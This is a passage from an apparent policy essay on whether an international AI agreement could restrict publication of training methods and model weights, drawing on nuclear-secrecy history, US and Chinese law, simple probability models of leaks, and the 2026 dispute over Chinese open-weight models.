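Under Article IX, the agency must also share reports of accidental discoveries with the Research Controls division, where every party has a representative. A government with a covert program could therefore receive the method through the procedure for containing it. Scher and colleagues suggest borrowing a rule from intelligence-sharing arrangements, under which the recipient may not pass information on without the originator's permission. This rule would not stop the recipient's own government from using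 the method. Telling the division only the type of method and the approximate saving, and keeping the full method in the home country, would be safer, but the other parties would then have to trust the home agency's description.

Under Article VIII, authors who want to appeal can ask the division to clarify or change its categories, but Articles VIII and IX set no deadline for an answer and provide no independent tribunal. The earlier version of the draft would have let the head of the international agency redraw the boundaries of restricted research immediately if delay posed a security risk. The change would lapse after 30 days unless the agency's council approved it. A project that was lawful when a team finished it could thus become unlawful the next day. The earlier version also treated a training run as approved if the agency did not respond within 30 days, unless the agency asked for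 more time. A similar deadline for papers would protect authors from endless delay, but it would also allow the publication of any paper that reviewers were too busy to check in time.

Containment would still have some value if the idea leaked. Under MIRI's draft, inspectors would check that medium-sized training runs used only approved methods, so a run with the new data order would stand out. Inspectors could not check a covert program that used hidden chips.

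Scher expects only limited benefits from these measures. The catalogue ranks pre-publication review eighth among 12 ways to monitor known organisations, behind AI-assisted checks of their code and resident auditors. Scher also argues that securing the methods laboratories already hold would delay a covert program at first, but would give no continuing assurance that the program had not advanced. Inspectors can recount the chips in a data centre, but they cannot check whether an unknown group has worked out a method. Scher adds that algorithmic secrets are hard to protect because they are often small pieces of knowledge. Publication restraint could therefore give inspectors and intelligence agencies more time to find a covert program, but it could not replace them.

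### Earlier secrecy laws

In 1940, before any law required it, American physicists withheld a measurement showing that graphite would work well in a nuclear reactor. German scientists got the measurement wrong, gave up on graphite and turned to heavy water, which they never obtained in sufficient quantity. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, cite a history that suggests the German program might have gone differently if its scientists had seen the American result. The case is encouraging for efforts to closely guard a short list of methods, because withholding a single measurement may have made the difference.

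Congress made restraint in publishing a legal requirement with the Atomic Energy Act of 1946. The Act classed information about atomic weapons, the production of fissionable material and the use of that material for power as "restricted data" unless a new commission released it. The rule applies to private and academic work as well as government work, so a physicist's idea can be restricted as soon as they have it. Lawyers call such information "born secret".

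Under a similar rule for AI, officials would not have to classify each paper to make it secret, but researchers would need to know in advance what the rule covered. That is harder to define for AI than for bombs, because the same training method can produce an office assistant or a system that the parties want to forbid. A leaked bomb design is also of little use without plutonium or enriched uranium, whereas Mark and Scher point out that the physical barriers to AI development are much lower.

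The political setting was also different, because American nuclear secrecy was a stopgap in the absence of an international agreement, whereas limits on AI publication would be part of one. The 1954 version of the Act barred most exchanges of restricted data with other countries until an international arrangement had established effective safeguards.

The born-secret rule has had one direct test in court. In February 1979 an editor at *The Progressive*, a political magazine, sent the Department of Energy a draft article on how hydrogen bombs work and asked officials to check its accuracy. As *U.S. v. The Progressive* recounts, the officials decided that it contained restricted data. The magazine rejected the government's offer to rewrite the article, and a federal judge stopped publication. In *United States v. Progressive, Inc* (1979), the defendants asked the U.S. District Court for the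 Western District of Wisconsin to reconsider, arguing that the article's three key concepts were already public. Then a newspaper printed a letter containing similar information, and the government dropped the case. According to *The H-Bomb Case*, the restraint lasted six months and 19 days.

Conditions strongly favored the government. The editor handed over the article in advance, the subject was the most destructive weapon ever built, and the judge agreed to block publication. The government still delayed the article by less than seven months, and the Supreme Court never decided whether the born-secret rule is constitutional. Punishing people after publication is also difficult, because a public trial can expose more of the secret. Mark and Scher note that, for this reason, agencies often deal with leaks through internal sanctions.

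Under the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, officials who decide that a patent application threatens national security can impose a secrecy order that forbids the inventor to publish, disclose or even use the invention. Scher and colleagues count hundreds of these orders on cryptography alone. The procedure depends on inventors bringing their ideas to the government. But an AI company can keep a training method secret from its rivals instead of patenting it, and an academic can post a preprint without applying for a patent.

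NATO members extended this kind of secrecy across borders in an agreement they signed in Paris in September 1960. When one government imposes secrecy on a defence invention, the others must protect matching patent applications that they receive under the agreed procedures. Only the government that imposed the secrecy can ask them to lift it, and it must give six weeks' notice. Parties to an AI agreement could adopt the same rule for papers, so that authors could not escape a restriction at home by submitting the work abroad. But the NATO agreement covers only applications for the same invention by the same applicant, so it does not restrict a second team that makes the discovery independently, which is common in AI.

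The closest precedent for deciding jointly what to publish is a series of declassification conferences that began in November 1947. The United States, Britain and Canada had developed much of their nuclear knowledge together during the war, so each could give away the others' secrets. Their officials and scientists met to agree on common rules for releasing information. Drafting such rules requires knowing the secrets, and the British delegation to the first conference, in Washington, included Klaus Fuchs, a physicist who was spying for the Soviet Union. These three governments were at least allies, whereas the Research Controls division would include rivals by design.

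### Speech and export law in the United States

No American agency has the power to classify privately funded AI research in general. Mark and Scher argue that Congress would have to grant it explicitly, because the Supreme Court now requires clear authorisation for regulations of great economic or political importance. Ordinary rulemaking would also be slow. The White House can take up to 90 days to review a proposed rule and another 90 to review the final one, with 30 to 60 days of public comment in between. If the computation needed for a given result falls threefold each year, it would nearly halve in that time. Congress could exempt the agency from these steps, and rules on military or foreign affairs can already skip public comment.

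The First Amendment, which protects freedom of speech, would still apply to restrictions on publication adopted under a treaty. In *Reid v. Covert* (1957), a plurality of the U.S. Supreme Court wrote that no agreement with a foreign nation can free Congress or the president from constitutional limits.

Papers would probably be the hardest to restrict. An order that stops someone from publishing is a "prior restraint", which American courts presume unconstitutional. In the Pentagon Papers case of 1971, the government failed to stop newspapers from printing a secret history of the Vietnam War. Mark and Scher take the test from that case to be that the government can block publication only if it would surely cause "direct, immediate, and irreparable" damage. A paper on cheaper training would rarely meet this test. Someone would first have to read it, find enough chips and train a dangerous model,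 and the paper might have saved them only a few months. Most of the harm would come from many such papers together, but a court would judge them one at a time. Mark and Scher add that the government had direct evidence of what nuclear weapons could do, whereas in 2025 it had no comparable demonstration for AI.

Courts are more willing to accept a licensing system if it has clear standards, quick decisions and access to judicial review, and if the government bears the burden of justifying a refusal. Mark and Scher think licences for releasing models could meet these conditions. Pre-publication review of papers could have the same safeguards, but officials would still be suppressing ideas because of their content, and the First Amendment is strictest about that kind of restriction.

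*Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010) is more helpful to regulators. The Supreme Court upheld a ban on "material support" for designated terrorist groups that covered even training in peaceful conflict resolution and required no proof that the groups planned an imminent attack. Mark and Scher suggest that similar reasoning could justify restricting the release of a dangerous open-weight model. The reasoning is harder to apply to papers, because the ruling concerned help given to particular groups and left people free to speak independently. Congress could more easily forbid Americans to advise a covert program than to publish something the program might use.

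Lawyers disagree about whether weights are speech. The leading software case began when the State Department refused to let Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student at Berkeley, share an encryption program and a paper about it. A district court held that both the paper and the human-readable source code were speech, according to Lawfare, a legal publication. The appeals court did not extend this protection to object code, the form of a program that a machine runs. Mark and Scher think weights resemble object code, since people don't communicate with one another through billions of unreadable numbers. They expect courts to protect training algorithms, which engineers write, read and discuss.

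In *Regulations Targeting Large Language Models Warrant Strict Scrutiny Under the First Amendment*, Paradis (2024) takes a more protective view of language models. Barthold (2026) does too, arguing in *AI + 1A* that a company makes protected editorial choices when it selects training data and decides how a model should behave. If that is right, the finished weights embody those choices, and a ban on releasing the weights might need a much stronger justification. In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) considers the question open but recommends building First Amendment protections into any licensing system. In *The Supreme Court's Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet*, Thorlin (2026) sees only a narrow path for federal regulation of open-weight models.

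No court has settled these questions. On its page for *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (Mark, 2025), MIRI describes Mark and Scher's analysis as a starting point outside its team's expertise. A rule restricting weights still looks easier to defend than one requiring secrecy for methods, and the parties should probably restrict weights first anyway.

The government could also rely on consent. In *Snepp v. United States* (1980), the Supreme Court enforced a former CIA officer's agreement to submit writings for review before publication. The government could put similar terms into research grants, contracts and security clearances. Scher and colleagues suggest that domestic restrictions could start with funding and publication. Such terms would bind many of the people who know the most valuable methods, but not independent researchers who hadn't signed an agreement.

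Export controls have a different weakness because the main regulations generally exclude unclassified technology and software that is already public, and university research intended for publication. An American company may need a licence to show controlled technology to a foreign colleague, even inside the United States, because the law deems this an export. It might therefore need a licence to send a method to one engineer in Shanghai, but not to post it on the open web. Publication restraint would require almost the reverse, since parties might want to share methods privately with one another's inspectors while keeping them off the web.

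The United States has nonetheless begun to apply export law to AI models. On 12 June 2026, the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to export Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5 to any foreign person, inside or outside the United States. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) reports that Anthropic could not check every user's nationality in real time and disabled the models for all its customers. For open-weight models, a licence requirement would have to take effect before release.

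The administration issued an executive order on advanced AI in the same month. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, found that the administration had still not released the accompanying framework in October, so it was unclear which models the system covered. If a court treated model releases as speech, a mandatory system with unpublished rules would probably fail the requirement for clear standards.

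### The tools available in China

The Chinese government would face fewer legal obstacles. Its state secrets law allows officials to classify scientific and technological information, and its Export Control Law of 2020 covers technology as well as goods. Its patent law requires a secrecy review before anyone applies for a foreign patent on an invention made in China. The government also keeps a catalogue of technologies that companies need permission to export. It added personalised recommendation algorithms to the catalogue in August 2020, when the US government was pressing ByteDance to sell TikTok's American business.

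China has some precedent for reviewing academic papers before publication. In 2020, two Chinese universities posted notices, which they later removed, saying that papers on the origin of the coronavirus needed central government approval before submission. China's constitution guarantees freedom of speech and of the press, but its courts do not strike down laws as unconstitutional, so an author would have little chance of overturning a refusal.

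The Chinese government has not used these powers against open AI research in general, and even the commerce ministry's October draft exempts what is already public. To take part in a secrecy rule, the government would have to stop laboratories from publishing new methods.

The two governments would also find it hard to rely on each other's promises. An American president could sign the agreement in good faith and then lose in court over the first disputed paper. A Chinese order could take effect within days, but it might be secret, and American officials would struggle to tell whether laboratories were obeying it. The interviews and resident auditors in Article IX would help them check. To address the American problem, the parties could agree that a court-ordered release is not a breach, provided that the government warns the other parties and appeals.

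## Why one publisher can defeat the restraint

A method stays secret only while everyone who knows it withholds it. If an American court cleared one disputed paper for publication, the method in it would stop being secret everywhere. A laboratory in Hangzhou or a professor in a state that never signed the agreement could have the same effect by posting the method online. A party that is alone in withholding its research therefore gains little, unless nobody else has made the same discovery.

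### Counting the holders

Suppose that n independent holders know a method and that each has a chance p of publishing it in a given year. The chance that all of them stay silent for the year is (1 − p)ⁿ, so the chance of release is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

If each holder has a 5% chance of publishing the method in a given year, the chance that at least one does so within a year is 23% with five holders and 64% with 20. The chance that the method stays secret for two years is 60% with five holders and 13% with 20. For a group of 20 to be as safe as a group of five, each member would have to cut its yearly chance of publishing from 5% to 1.3%.

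The holder most willing to publish matters most. If four laboratories each have a 1% chance of publishing and a fifth has a 50% chance, the chance that at least one publishes is 52%. Even if the four careful laboratories never published, it would fall only to 50%.

In practice, holders do not decide independently. If the same events push them all towards publishing, their releases will cluster in the same years, and the risk in an average year will be lower than the formula gives. But a holder who expects a rival to publish soon has a reason to publish first, which raises the risk. The number of holders also grows as others rediscover the method. For weights, n includes every laboratory that has trained a model with the relevant capability, because a covert program can use any of those models.

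### When the most optimistic holder decides

A secret can get out even when every holder is careful and unselfish. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) describes a group whose members care only about the common good. Any member can take a step that affects everybody. Each estimates the value of the step, with some random error, and acts if the estimate is positive. A single overestimate can therefore lead to a harmful step, because the most optimistic member decides for the whole group.

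Suppose publishing a method would do harm equal to one standard deviation of the errors in the holders' estimates. A single holder would wrongly publish 16% of the time. The chance that at least one holder publishes is about 50% with four holders and 97% with 20. Bostrom and colleagues cite *The Progressive*'s article on the hydrogen bomb. Probably only four governments knew how the bomb worked, and each had decided to keep it secret, but the magazine's staff worked out the mechanism and judged that publishing it would do more good than harm.

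"The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity" suggests several remedies. Holders can share their evidence and reasoning in the hope of agreeing, although this is awkward when the dispute is about whether to share information. A holder who can't consult the others can still allow for the curse by asking what publication would be worth if everybody else had considered it and declined. In one version of the model, if there are two holders, each should publish only if the estimated benefit exceeds 0.54 standard deviations. If there are four, it should exceed a full standard deviation. Holders can also keep their own opinions but leave the decision to a vote, a law or an institution.

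The strongest reason for making restraint joint is that, under national laws alone, the country most in favor of publication would decide for the world. But if every party could veto a paper's release, the most fearful party would decide, and the public would lose papers that most parties considered safe. Majority voting in the Research Controls division of MIRI's draft would be less prone to either mistake.

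A fair objection is that mavericks have often been right. Most officials who could have leaked the Pentagon Papers would presumably have voted against it, yet many people are glad that Daniel Ellsberg leaked them. Bostrom and colleagues reply that people may remember mavericks' successes better than their failures. They add that scholars in past centuries were probably too deferential, so a little rashness may have helped, whereas scientists today win prizes for being original and first.

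The model leaves out self-interest. Better reasoning about the common good won't restrain a company that publishes to attract customers, or a scientist who would lose their career by not publishing.

### Szilard and Joliot-Curie in 1939

Physicists ran into both problems in 1939. In January, news reached New York that uranium atoms split when neutrons hit them. If each split released more than one new neutron, a chain reaction, and perhaps a bomb, might be possible. Leo Szilard, a Hungarian refugee, had worried about this since 1933 and wanted physicists to keep their results secret. According to Weart's *Scientists with a secret*, Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, replied "Nuts!"

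On 2 February Szilard wrote to Frédéric Joliot-Curie in Paris, warning of dangerous bombs and promising to cable if the Americans agreed on any restrictions. Fermi wrote to Paris two days later without mentioning secrecy. Weeks passed with no cable, and in mid-March Joliot-Curie's group reported in *Nature* that splitting uranium releases neutrons.

Fermi and Szilard had just found the same thing and, after an argument, had asked the *Physical Review* to hold their papers. Fermi now thought there was no secret left to keep. Szilard pointed out that nobody had yet published the number of neutrons per split, which would decide whether a chain reaction could work. On 31 March Szilard's friend Victor Weisskopf cabled a plan to Paris. Physicists would still send papers to journals, to establish who had been first, but the journals would delay printing them. Laboratories in the United States, Britain,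 France and Denmark would exchange the manuscripts privately. Leading British physicists promised support, a group in Washington agreed to withhold its papers, and Niels Bohr went along, though he doubted it would work.

Joliot-Curie's group answered that the plan was reasonable but came too late, because a news service had already reported the Washington group's work. Szilard explained the next day that this work concerned a different, harmless effect. Joliot-Curie replied that they should publish now.

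Weart finds several other reasons for the refusal. Joliot-Curie believed in open science. The French feared that if they kept silent, rivals would overtake them and they would then struggle to raise money for nuclear power. They doubted that everyone would keep to an unprecedented pact that, as far as they knew, only two refugees were promoting. They also expected private copies of papers to reach Germany. In later letters to Szilard, Joliot-Curie accepted the principle of an agreement, but only if it covered every laboratory capable of doing the work.

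That condition was sound, but the French badly overestimated how many laboratories were racing to do the same experiment. Only one other group, at Columbia, was doing a similar one, and it was already holding back its papers. When holders of a method overestimate how many others have it, each may decide that secrecy is hopeless and publish. A joint body that knew who had the method could correct this mistake, provided the holders believed what it told them.

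On 22 April *Nature* published the French estimate of three to four neutrons per split. The true figure is about 2.5, but the paper convinced many physicists that a chain reaction was a real possibility. One of them warned the British government. In Germany, one physicist wrote to the education ministry and two others to the War Office. Weart concludes that the paper set off official research programs in Britain and Germany, and perhaps in the Soviet Union.

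### Why the 1940 attempt held

When war broke out in September 1939, scientists in France, Britain and Germany stopped publishing on fission, but Americans continued. Szilard held back a paper on reactors and persuaded a few colleagues to withhold work too. He also asked a government committee to consider extra pay for young physicists, who would lose the publications they needed to make their names. The committee did almost nothing. In late May 1940, Szilard persuaded Louis Turner of Princeton to withhold a paper. Turner didn't realise that it described the easiest route to a bomb, through the element now called plutonium. In June, two physicists at Berkeley published the first step of that route because they hadn't noticed its connection with fission.

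The protests that followed helped Gregory Breit, a physicist at the University of Wisconsin, who had just persuaded the National Research Council to set up a committee on publication. Breit asked journal editors to submit papers on fission before printing them. A subcommittee read them by post, cleared the harmless ones and circulated the rest to a limited number of researchers. Within weeks the subcommittee fully controlled what American journals printed on fission. The scheme was voluntary and the government had no part in it, yet it was still nominally in force in June 1945, according to Smyth's *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes*, the official history of the bomb project.

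The war was probably the main reason Breit's plan succeeded. France was collapsing as he wrote to the editors, and Ernest Lawrence, the head of the Berkeley laboratory, admitted that he would have opposed the plan six months earlier. The war had also silenced the foreign laboratories most likely to publish first. The plan needed only a few editors to cooperate, since nearly all important American physics papers went through the *Physical Review*. Breit also wrote on behalf of a national scientific body, whereas the French had heard from two refugees.

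Breit could also offer authors the prospect of eventual publication, with the original dates and an acknowledgement of their public spirit. APS News' *How the Discovery Papers on Plutonium Were Finally Published* (2024) describes how three physicists discussed in 1946 whether it was time to release withheld results. The committee did not have to resist growing numbers of frustrated authors for long, because most American physicists soon joined war work and, as Smyth notes, almost no papers were left to refer to it.

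An AI agreement could easily copy the dated deposit and the promise of later credit. It would have no small group of editors to rely on, because AI researchers can post papers and code themselves. It would also have to hold between rivals, while Breit's scheme covered a single country on the edge of war. (Even there, the silence later gave a Soviet physicist a clue.)

### What each side would give up

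Chinese AI companies have a stronger version of Joliot-Curie's worry about money. DW reports that American limits on advanced chips led them to concentrate on open models that were good enough for most uses. Users choose these models largely because they are cheap, according to the Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China’s Open AI Models* (2026). Because the weights are public, any company with servers can offer them, and competition pushes the price towards the cost of computing.

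Publishing a model's weights lets an American business use a Chinese model without sending its data to a Chinese company. If Moonshot could sell Kimi only from its own servers, it would probably lose many of these customers and need many more chips to serve the rest. The Chinese government would also lose influence, because developers around the world now build their products on Qwen and DeepSeek.

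The leading American laboratories would give up few sales and lose their cheapest competitors. David Sacks, an outside adviser to the White House, has accused them of wanting the government to eliminate open-source competition. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) also notes that they stand to benefit from closer scrutiny of open weights. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published in September, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), argued that a coordinated slowdown could give developers time for safety work while preserving their commercial advantage and the United States' lead. He was proposing slower progress in capabilities, not secrecy about methods, but that would probably not reassure a Chinese negotiator.

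American interests are divided too. Start-ups and cloud companies that host open models would lose business, and university researchers would lose models whose internals they can study.

### The 2026 dispute over Chinese open weights

On 16 July 2026, Moonshot released Kimi K3, which came close to the best American models on benchmarks and cost far less to use. Four days later, Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026) reported signs that the administration could ban the most advanced Chinese models. Officials had considered several narrower measures in 2025, but colleagues who opposed regulation stopped all of them. One measure would have put Chinese laboratories on the Entity List, effectively cutting off American access without a licence. Another would have made American companies that hosted Chinese models liable for security breaches.

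*Reported US push to ban Chinese AI models reflects anxiety* (Zhang, 2026), an article in the state-run *Global Times*, cited Chinese experts who saw the reported push as a sign of American anxiety about losing a technological monopoly. A proposal for joint restraint made during such a dispute would probably meet the same reaction.

The White House soon settled on a different position, supporting open weights but accusing Moonshot of secretly distilling Anthropic's Fable model on a large scale. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said sanctions and the Entity List were possible responses to such theft, according to Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026).

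The industry letter against premature restrictions appeared on 24 July with 25 signatories. Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026) reports that Google and OpenAI were not among them but signed within days. Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) says that more than 270 companies and organisations had signed by 3 August. The signatories concede that modified versions of released weights are hard to trace. They argue that cyber defenders need models as capable as those attackers use, and that relying on a few closed models would create single points of failure.

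Anthropic did not sign. In a company statement, Amodei wrote that Anthropic had never advocated a ban on open weights, and he called open models without dangerous capabilities a public good. He acknowledged that banning American businesses from using Chinese models would protect American AI companies from competition, but argued that it would do little for security, since terrorists and criminals are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses. He thinks the most dangerous model might be one that China trained in secret and gave only to its army and security services. He asked instead for tighter chip controls, action against industrial-scale distillation, and compulsory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed. The tests would have to be global to be effective, and he thinks China might agree to them.

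Amodei's argument against banning American use of the weights also applies to covert programs, because the weights would stay on the internet, where anyone could download them. Moonshot would lose its American customers, who are one of its reasons for releasing weights, but it could still sell to the rest of the world. Publication restraint would have to stop the release itself, which only the Chinese government could do.

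The United States has not banned Chinese open-weight models, and by mid-October it had not put any Chinese open-weight company on the Entity List over distillation, according to *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models—Yet It Is Taking Action* (Zhou, 2026). *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* (AsiaOne, 2026) reports that in November officials were discussing a much milder step, which would require American companies that use Chinese models (as Airbnb does for its customer service agent) to tell the public.

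Other proposals would have the United States publish more. Hedlin wants the government to promise tens of billions of dollars to American developers who deliver open-weight models that meet performance and safety standards. Closed laboratories could also sell these developers the right to distil their models. The Manhattan Institute proposes letting laboratories cooperate against theft and distillation without breaking antitrust law if they release capable open-weight models on a regular schedule after independent risk tests.

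Hedlin argues that American open models would also help diplomacy, because two governments with similar models can make comparable commitments. This is a good point about bargaining, but releasing the models would make later restraint harder. A government can't recall released weights the way it can dismantle a missile built as a bargaining chip. Each release would give covert programs a better starting point, and the new American developers would become another lobby against any limit on releases.

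### What could pay for restraint

A bargain that Chinese companies could accept would need to give them some other way to reach users, such as guaranteed access to foreign markets. Just Security's *Regulate, Don't Ban, Chinese AI Models* suggests the United States could admit any model, including Chinese open-weight ones, that passes tests for dangerous capabilities and loss of control. Under publication restraint, the parties could promise the same access to closed Chinese models. Moonshot might license its weights to a few inspected cloud companies in each country, which would preserve some price competition and let customers keep their data in their own country. Each extra host would give spies another place to steal the weights, but the weights would no longer be free for anyone to download.

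The United States could also offer China chips, since a chip shortage helped push Chinese companies towards open weights. With more chips, those companies could serve more customers themselves. Under MIRI's draft, the chips would go into monitored facilities. But Amodei and many in Washington oppose selling powerful chips to China at all, and China would keep the chips if the agreement collapsed.

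A simpler option is for governments to pay laboratories for models they withhold, much as Hedlin proposes paying them for models they release. Szilard's proposal to pay young physicists is a small precedent. Governments would find the price hard to set, because a laboratory could exaggerate what it had planned to publish.

The parties could also allow delayed release, under which any laboratory could publish a model's weights once the model had fallen far enough behind the frontier. Chinese companies would keep some of their users and their reputation for openness. The drawback is that covert programs would still get old models, which would matter most if the parties had halted their own progress and the old models were nearly as good as the best. DeepSeek already decides on releases by comparing its models with others, so such a rule would be familiar to it.

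Market access combined with delayed release looks like the most promising offer, because it would make up for some of what Chinese companies lose and would not send China more chips. It would not fully replace the influence that comes from letting anyone build on a model for free. The closed American laboratories would probably also have to make a visible concession, such as giving inspectors access to their unpublished methods. Otherwise Beijing could reasonably say that only Chinese companies were making concessions.

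### Publishers outside the agreement

Even if the United States and China agreed, developers in other countries could keep publishing. The signatories of the July letter include Mistral in France, Cohere in Canada and Sakana AI in Japan. Governments that depend on open weights may prefer to stay outside the agreement.

How much a publisher outside the agreement weakens the restraint depends on how far it lags behind the parties. If a laboratory in a non-party country reaches each method two years after the parties and publishes it at once, the parties can keep methods from a covert program for at most two years. The lag might grow once the laboratory can no longer read the parties' papers, or shrink if the parties' researchers move there.

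The MIRI Technical Governance Team takes seriously the risk that researchers will move to states outside the agreement. Such a state could gain a great deal by attracting even a handful of frontier researchers. A party could also cheat by quietly moving its own research to a non-party. Companies outside the agreement could undercut those inside, which would then lobby their governments to stay out or leave.

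Under MIRI's draft agreement, a citizen of a party who moved abroad and assisted prohibited research there would still break the rules and risk arrest. The parties would also discourage researchers with sensitive knowledge from travelling to rogue states, protect whistleblowers, and pay former AI developers to do safer research, which would make them more expensive to hire away. If each placement cost $500,000 a year (an invented figure), placing the roughly 5,000 technical staff of the top AI companies would cost $2.5 billion a year.

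A secrecy rule would probably drive away fewer company researchers than a halt would, because they could continue their work. Academics would have more reason to leave, since their careers depend on publishing. The draft bans assistance only with prohibited research, so a secrecy rule would need its own ban, covering anyone who learned a restricted method before leaving.

MIRI proposes both rewards and penalties for non-parties. States that joined would get access to the parties' computing clusters for beneficial uses, and poorer ones would also get technical help. Those that stayed out would face bans on imports of their AI services, possible sanctions, and a shortage of advanced chips. The parties could enforce that shortage because a few companies in the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands and South Korea control most of the supply chain. If a non-party seemed to be moving towards superintelligence,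 the parties could escalate to cyberattacks and the seizure or destruction of hardware.

These measures are better at stopping a non-party from training a frontier model than from publishing a method. Many useful methods come from small experiments, so a university with very few chips could still make a valuable discovery. Its foreign staff would have no obligations to the parties, and few governments would support sanctions over a computer science paper. The MIRI Technical Governance Team accepts that better algorithms developed outside the agreement could eventually cancel the parties' advantage in chips, but expects this to take a state with few chips many years. That estimate is less reassuring if the state publishes its findings, because a covert program elsewhere may already have the chips to use them.

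## Leaks, theft and what silence reveals

A covert program could steal a frontier method even if nobody published it. A common objection to publication restraint is that it would only make such a program switch from reading papers to spying, while honest researchers lost access to the methods.

The objection combines three claims: that secrecy makes theft more worthwhile, that stolen knowledge arrives quickly enough to cancel the delay, and that a sudden silence shows rivals which research matters.

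Secrecy makes theft more worthwhile. Stealing a method that a laboratory is about to publish gains a rival a few months at most, while stealing one that it would never publish saves all the time that rediscovery would have taken. In the worked example, a year's worth of the field's secrets would save an isolated program 2.7 years. A government would pay well for that, and spies who got in to copy methods might well take weights too. The parties should therefore expect more espionage under restraint. That alone doesn't make publishing the better choice, since a covert program gets every published method without spying.

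### Flyorov's letter to Stalin

In April 1942, Georgy Flyorov, a 29-year-old Red Army lieutenant, wrote to Stalin urging him to take up the uranium problem. Before the war, he and Konstantin Petrzhak had discovered that uranium nuclei sometimes split spontaneously. Flyorov had looked through recent physics journals from the United States, Britain and Germany, found no mention of fission, and concluded that physicists there were working on it in secret. His earlier letters to the government's science representative had gone unanswered, according to *Stalin, Fuchs and the Soviet Bombs*, a letter by the physicist Abraham Pais in *Physics Today*.

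This is the best-known case of scientific secrecy backfiring, but Flyorov's letter may have changed little. Soviet officials had received other warnings. In February 1941 the physicist V.A. Maslov had proposed military uses of atomic energy to the defence commissar, relying largely on research published abroad (Maslov, 1941, *Letter from V.A. Maslov to People’s Commissar of Defence of USSR*). In September 1941 a Soviet spy in London confirmed that Britain had decided to build a bomb, according to the Carnegie Corporation's (1995) summary of the historian David Holloway's work. Igor Golovin, who worked on the Soviet bomb, thought Flyorov's letter might have played some role but said it was unclear what had changed the government's mind. In November 1942 Stalin asked four senior scientists how seriously to take his information about a possible bomb, and then ordered a project to begin.

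Flyorov could also infer very little from the silence. He could tell that foreign physicists had a secret, but not that graphite would work in a reactor or that plutonium offered the easiest route to a bomb. Publishing would have alerted the Soviet government too, as the French paper of April 1939 had alerted the British and German governments, and it would also have supplied the physics.

An AI agreement would be public, so nobody would have to infer it from missing papers, as the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov inferred the American atomic bomb project in 1942. The leading American laboratories also stopped describing their best methods some time ago. The remaining danger is that rivals could work out which subjects matter most by noticing which ones researchers stop publishing on.

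Suppose a covert program follows 50 research topics, five of which contain a valuable method. In a normal year, publication stops on a tenth of all topics because researchers lose interest. If the parties withhold only the five valuable topics, the program sees nine or ten go quiet, and slightly more than half of those are valuable. If the parties withhold 25 topics, including the five, it sees 27 or 28 go quiet, and fewer than one in five is valuable. But the parties are then also withholding 20 harmless topics from everyone else.

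This is a drawback of the short, closely guarded list, which otherwise looks like the most effective kind of restraint. The parties could hide the list by delaying whole categories of papers for a few months and withholding a few for longer, though the gaps would begin to show once the other papers came out. They could also introduce all the restrictions at once, so that papers on a single topic didn't stop appearing just after a breakthrough. The drawback is also limited because a covert program with few chips doesn't have the compute to investigate every gap it notices. Knowing that a subject is important saves the program some searching, but the program still has to find the method.

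### How much time the atomic spies saved

Most of what the Soviet Union secretly learned about the American bomb came from people. The most valuable was Klaus Fuchs, who worked at Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the bomb, and whom Britain later sent to the first declassification conference. He told Soviet intelligence about implosion, the method of setting off a bomb by squeezing plutonium with ordinary explosives.

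Yuli Khariton, who led the Soviet design work, told The Independent that stolen American plans brought the first Soviet test forward by two or three years. The Federation of American Scientists says that, "according to some estimates", all the Western scientists who passed on secrets together brought it forward by about two years.

American forecasts are roughly consistent with this. Asterisk's *How Long Until Armageddon?* describes a 1946 estimate that the Soviet Union would need five years, or until 1951, to build a bomb. In 1948 Arthur Compton, who had directed the wartime reactor laboratory in Chicago, said it would take until at least 1952 and that he wouldn't be surprised if it took until 1970. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949. But the forecasters could have been wrong for reasons other than espionage. Soviet teams seized uranium in central Europe at the end of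 the war, which by their own account saved them at least a year.

People still disagree about how much credit the spies deserve. A book review published by the CIA calls the 1949 test "the direct result" of Soviet infiltration of the American project. According to *Soviet scientists speak out*, Khariton and his colleague Yuri Smirnov rejected a similar claim by the KGB and pointed to Soviet physicists' work before 1941. The two positions are closer than they sound, because spying can explain why a country tested a bomb as early as 1949 even if it could have built one without spies. Khariton seems to have believed something like this.

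If Khariton's estimate is right, espionage cut the Soviet lag behind the United States from six or seven years to four. Secrecy doesn't account for all of the remaining four years. The first Soviet reactor started in December 1946, and the bomb of 1949 contained all the plutonium the country had accumulated. Even if the Americans had published their design in full, Soviet engineers would still have had to make the plutonium. An AI program that already has hidden chips wouldn't face that wait, and could start using a stolen method within weeks.

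Stolen knowledge can also be wrong. When Fuchs worked at Los Alamos, American physicists were considering a hydrogen bomb design that later turned out not to work. After Fuchs was arrested, Robert Oppenheimer told Pais he hoped Fuchs had told the Russians everything he knew about it, because that would set them back several years. According to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, Hans Bethe, who led the theoretical division at Los Alamos during the war, dismissed the popular belief that Fuchs had given the Soviet Union useful hydrogen bomb secrets.

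Scher cites practitioners who say that many AI methods succeed in small experiments and then scale poorly. If a spy stole a laboratory's list of current experiments, most of the methods on it would eventually fail, and a program short of chips would struggle to find the ones that work. Stealing the code for a finished model would avoid this problem, because the laboratory would already have identified which methods work.

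### The gas centrifuge

The closest precedent for jointly withholding an AI method is probably the gas centrifuge, a machine for enriching uranium. Natural uranium contains very little of the isotope that bombs need. A centrifuge spins uranium in gas form at high speed to separate that isotope, which is slightly lighter, from the rest. Each machine enriches the gas only slightly, so a plant connects many of them in a "cascade".

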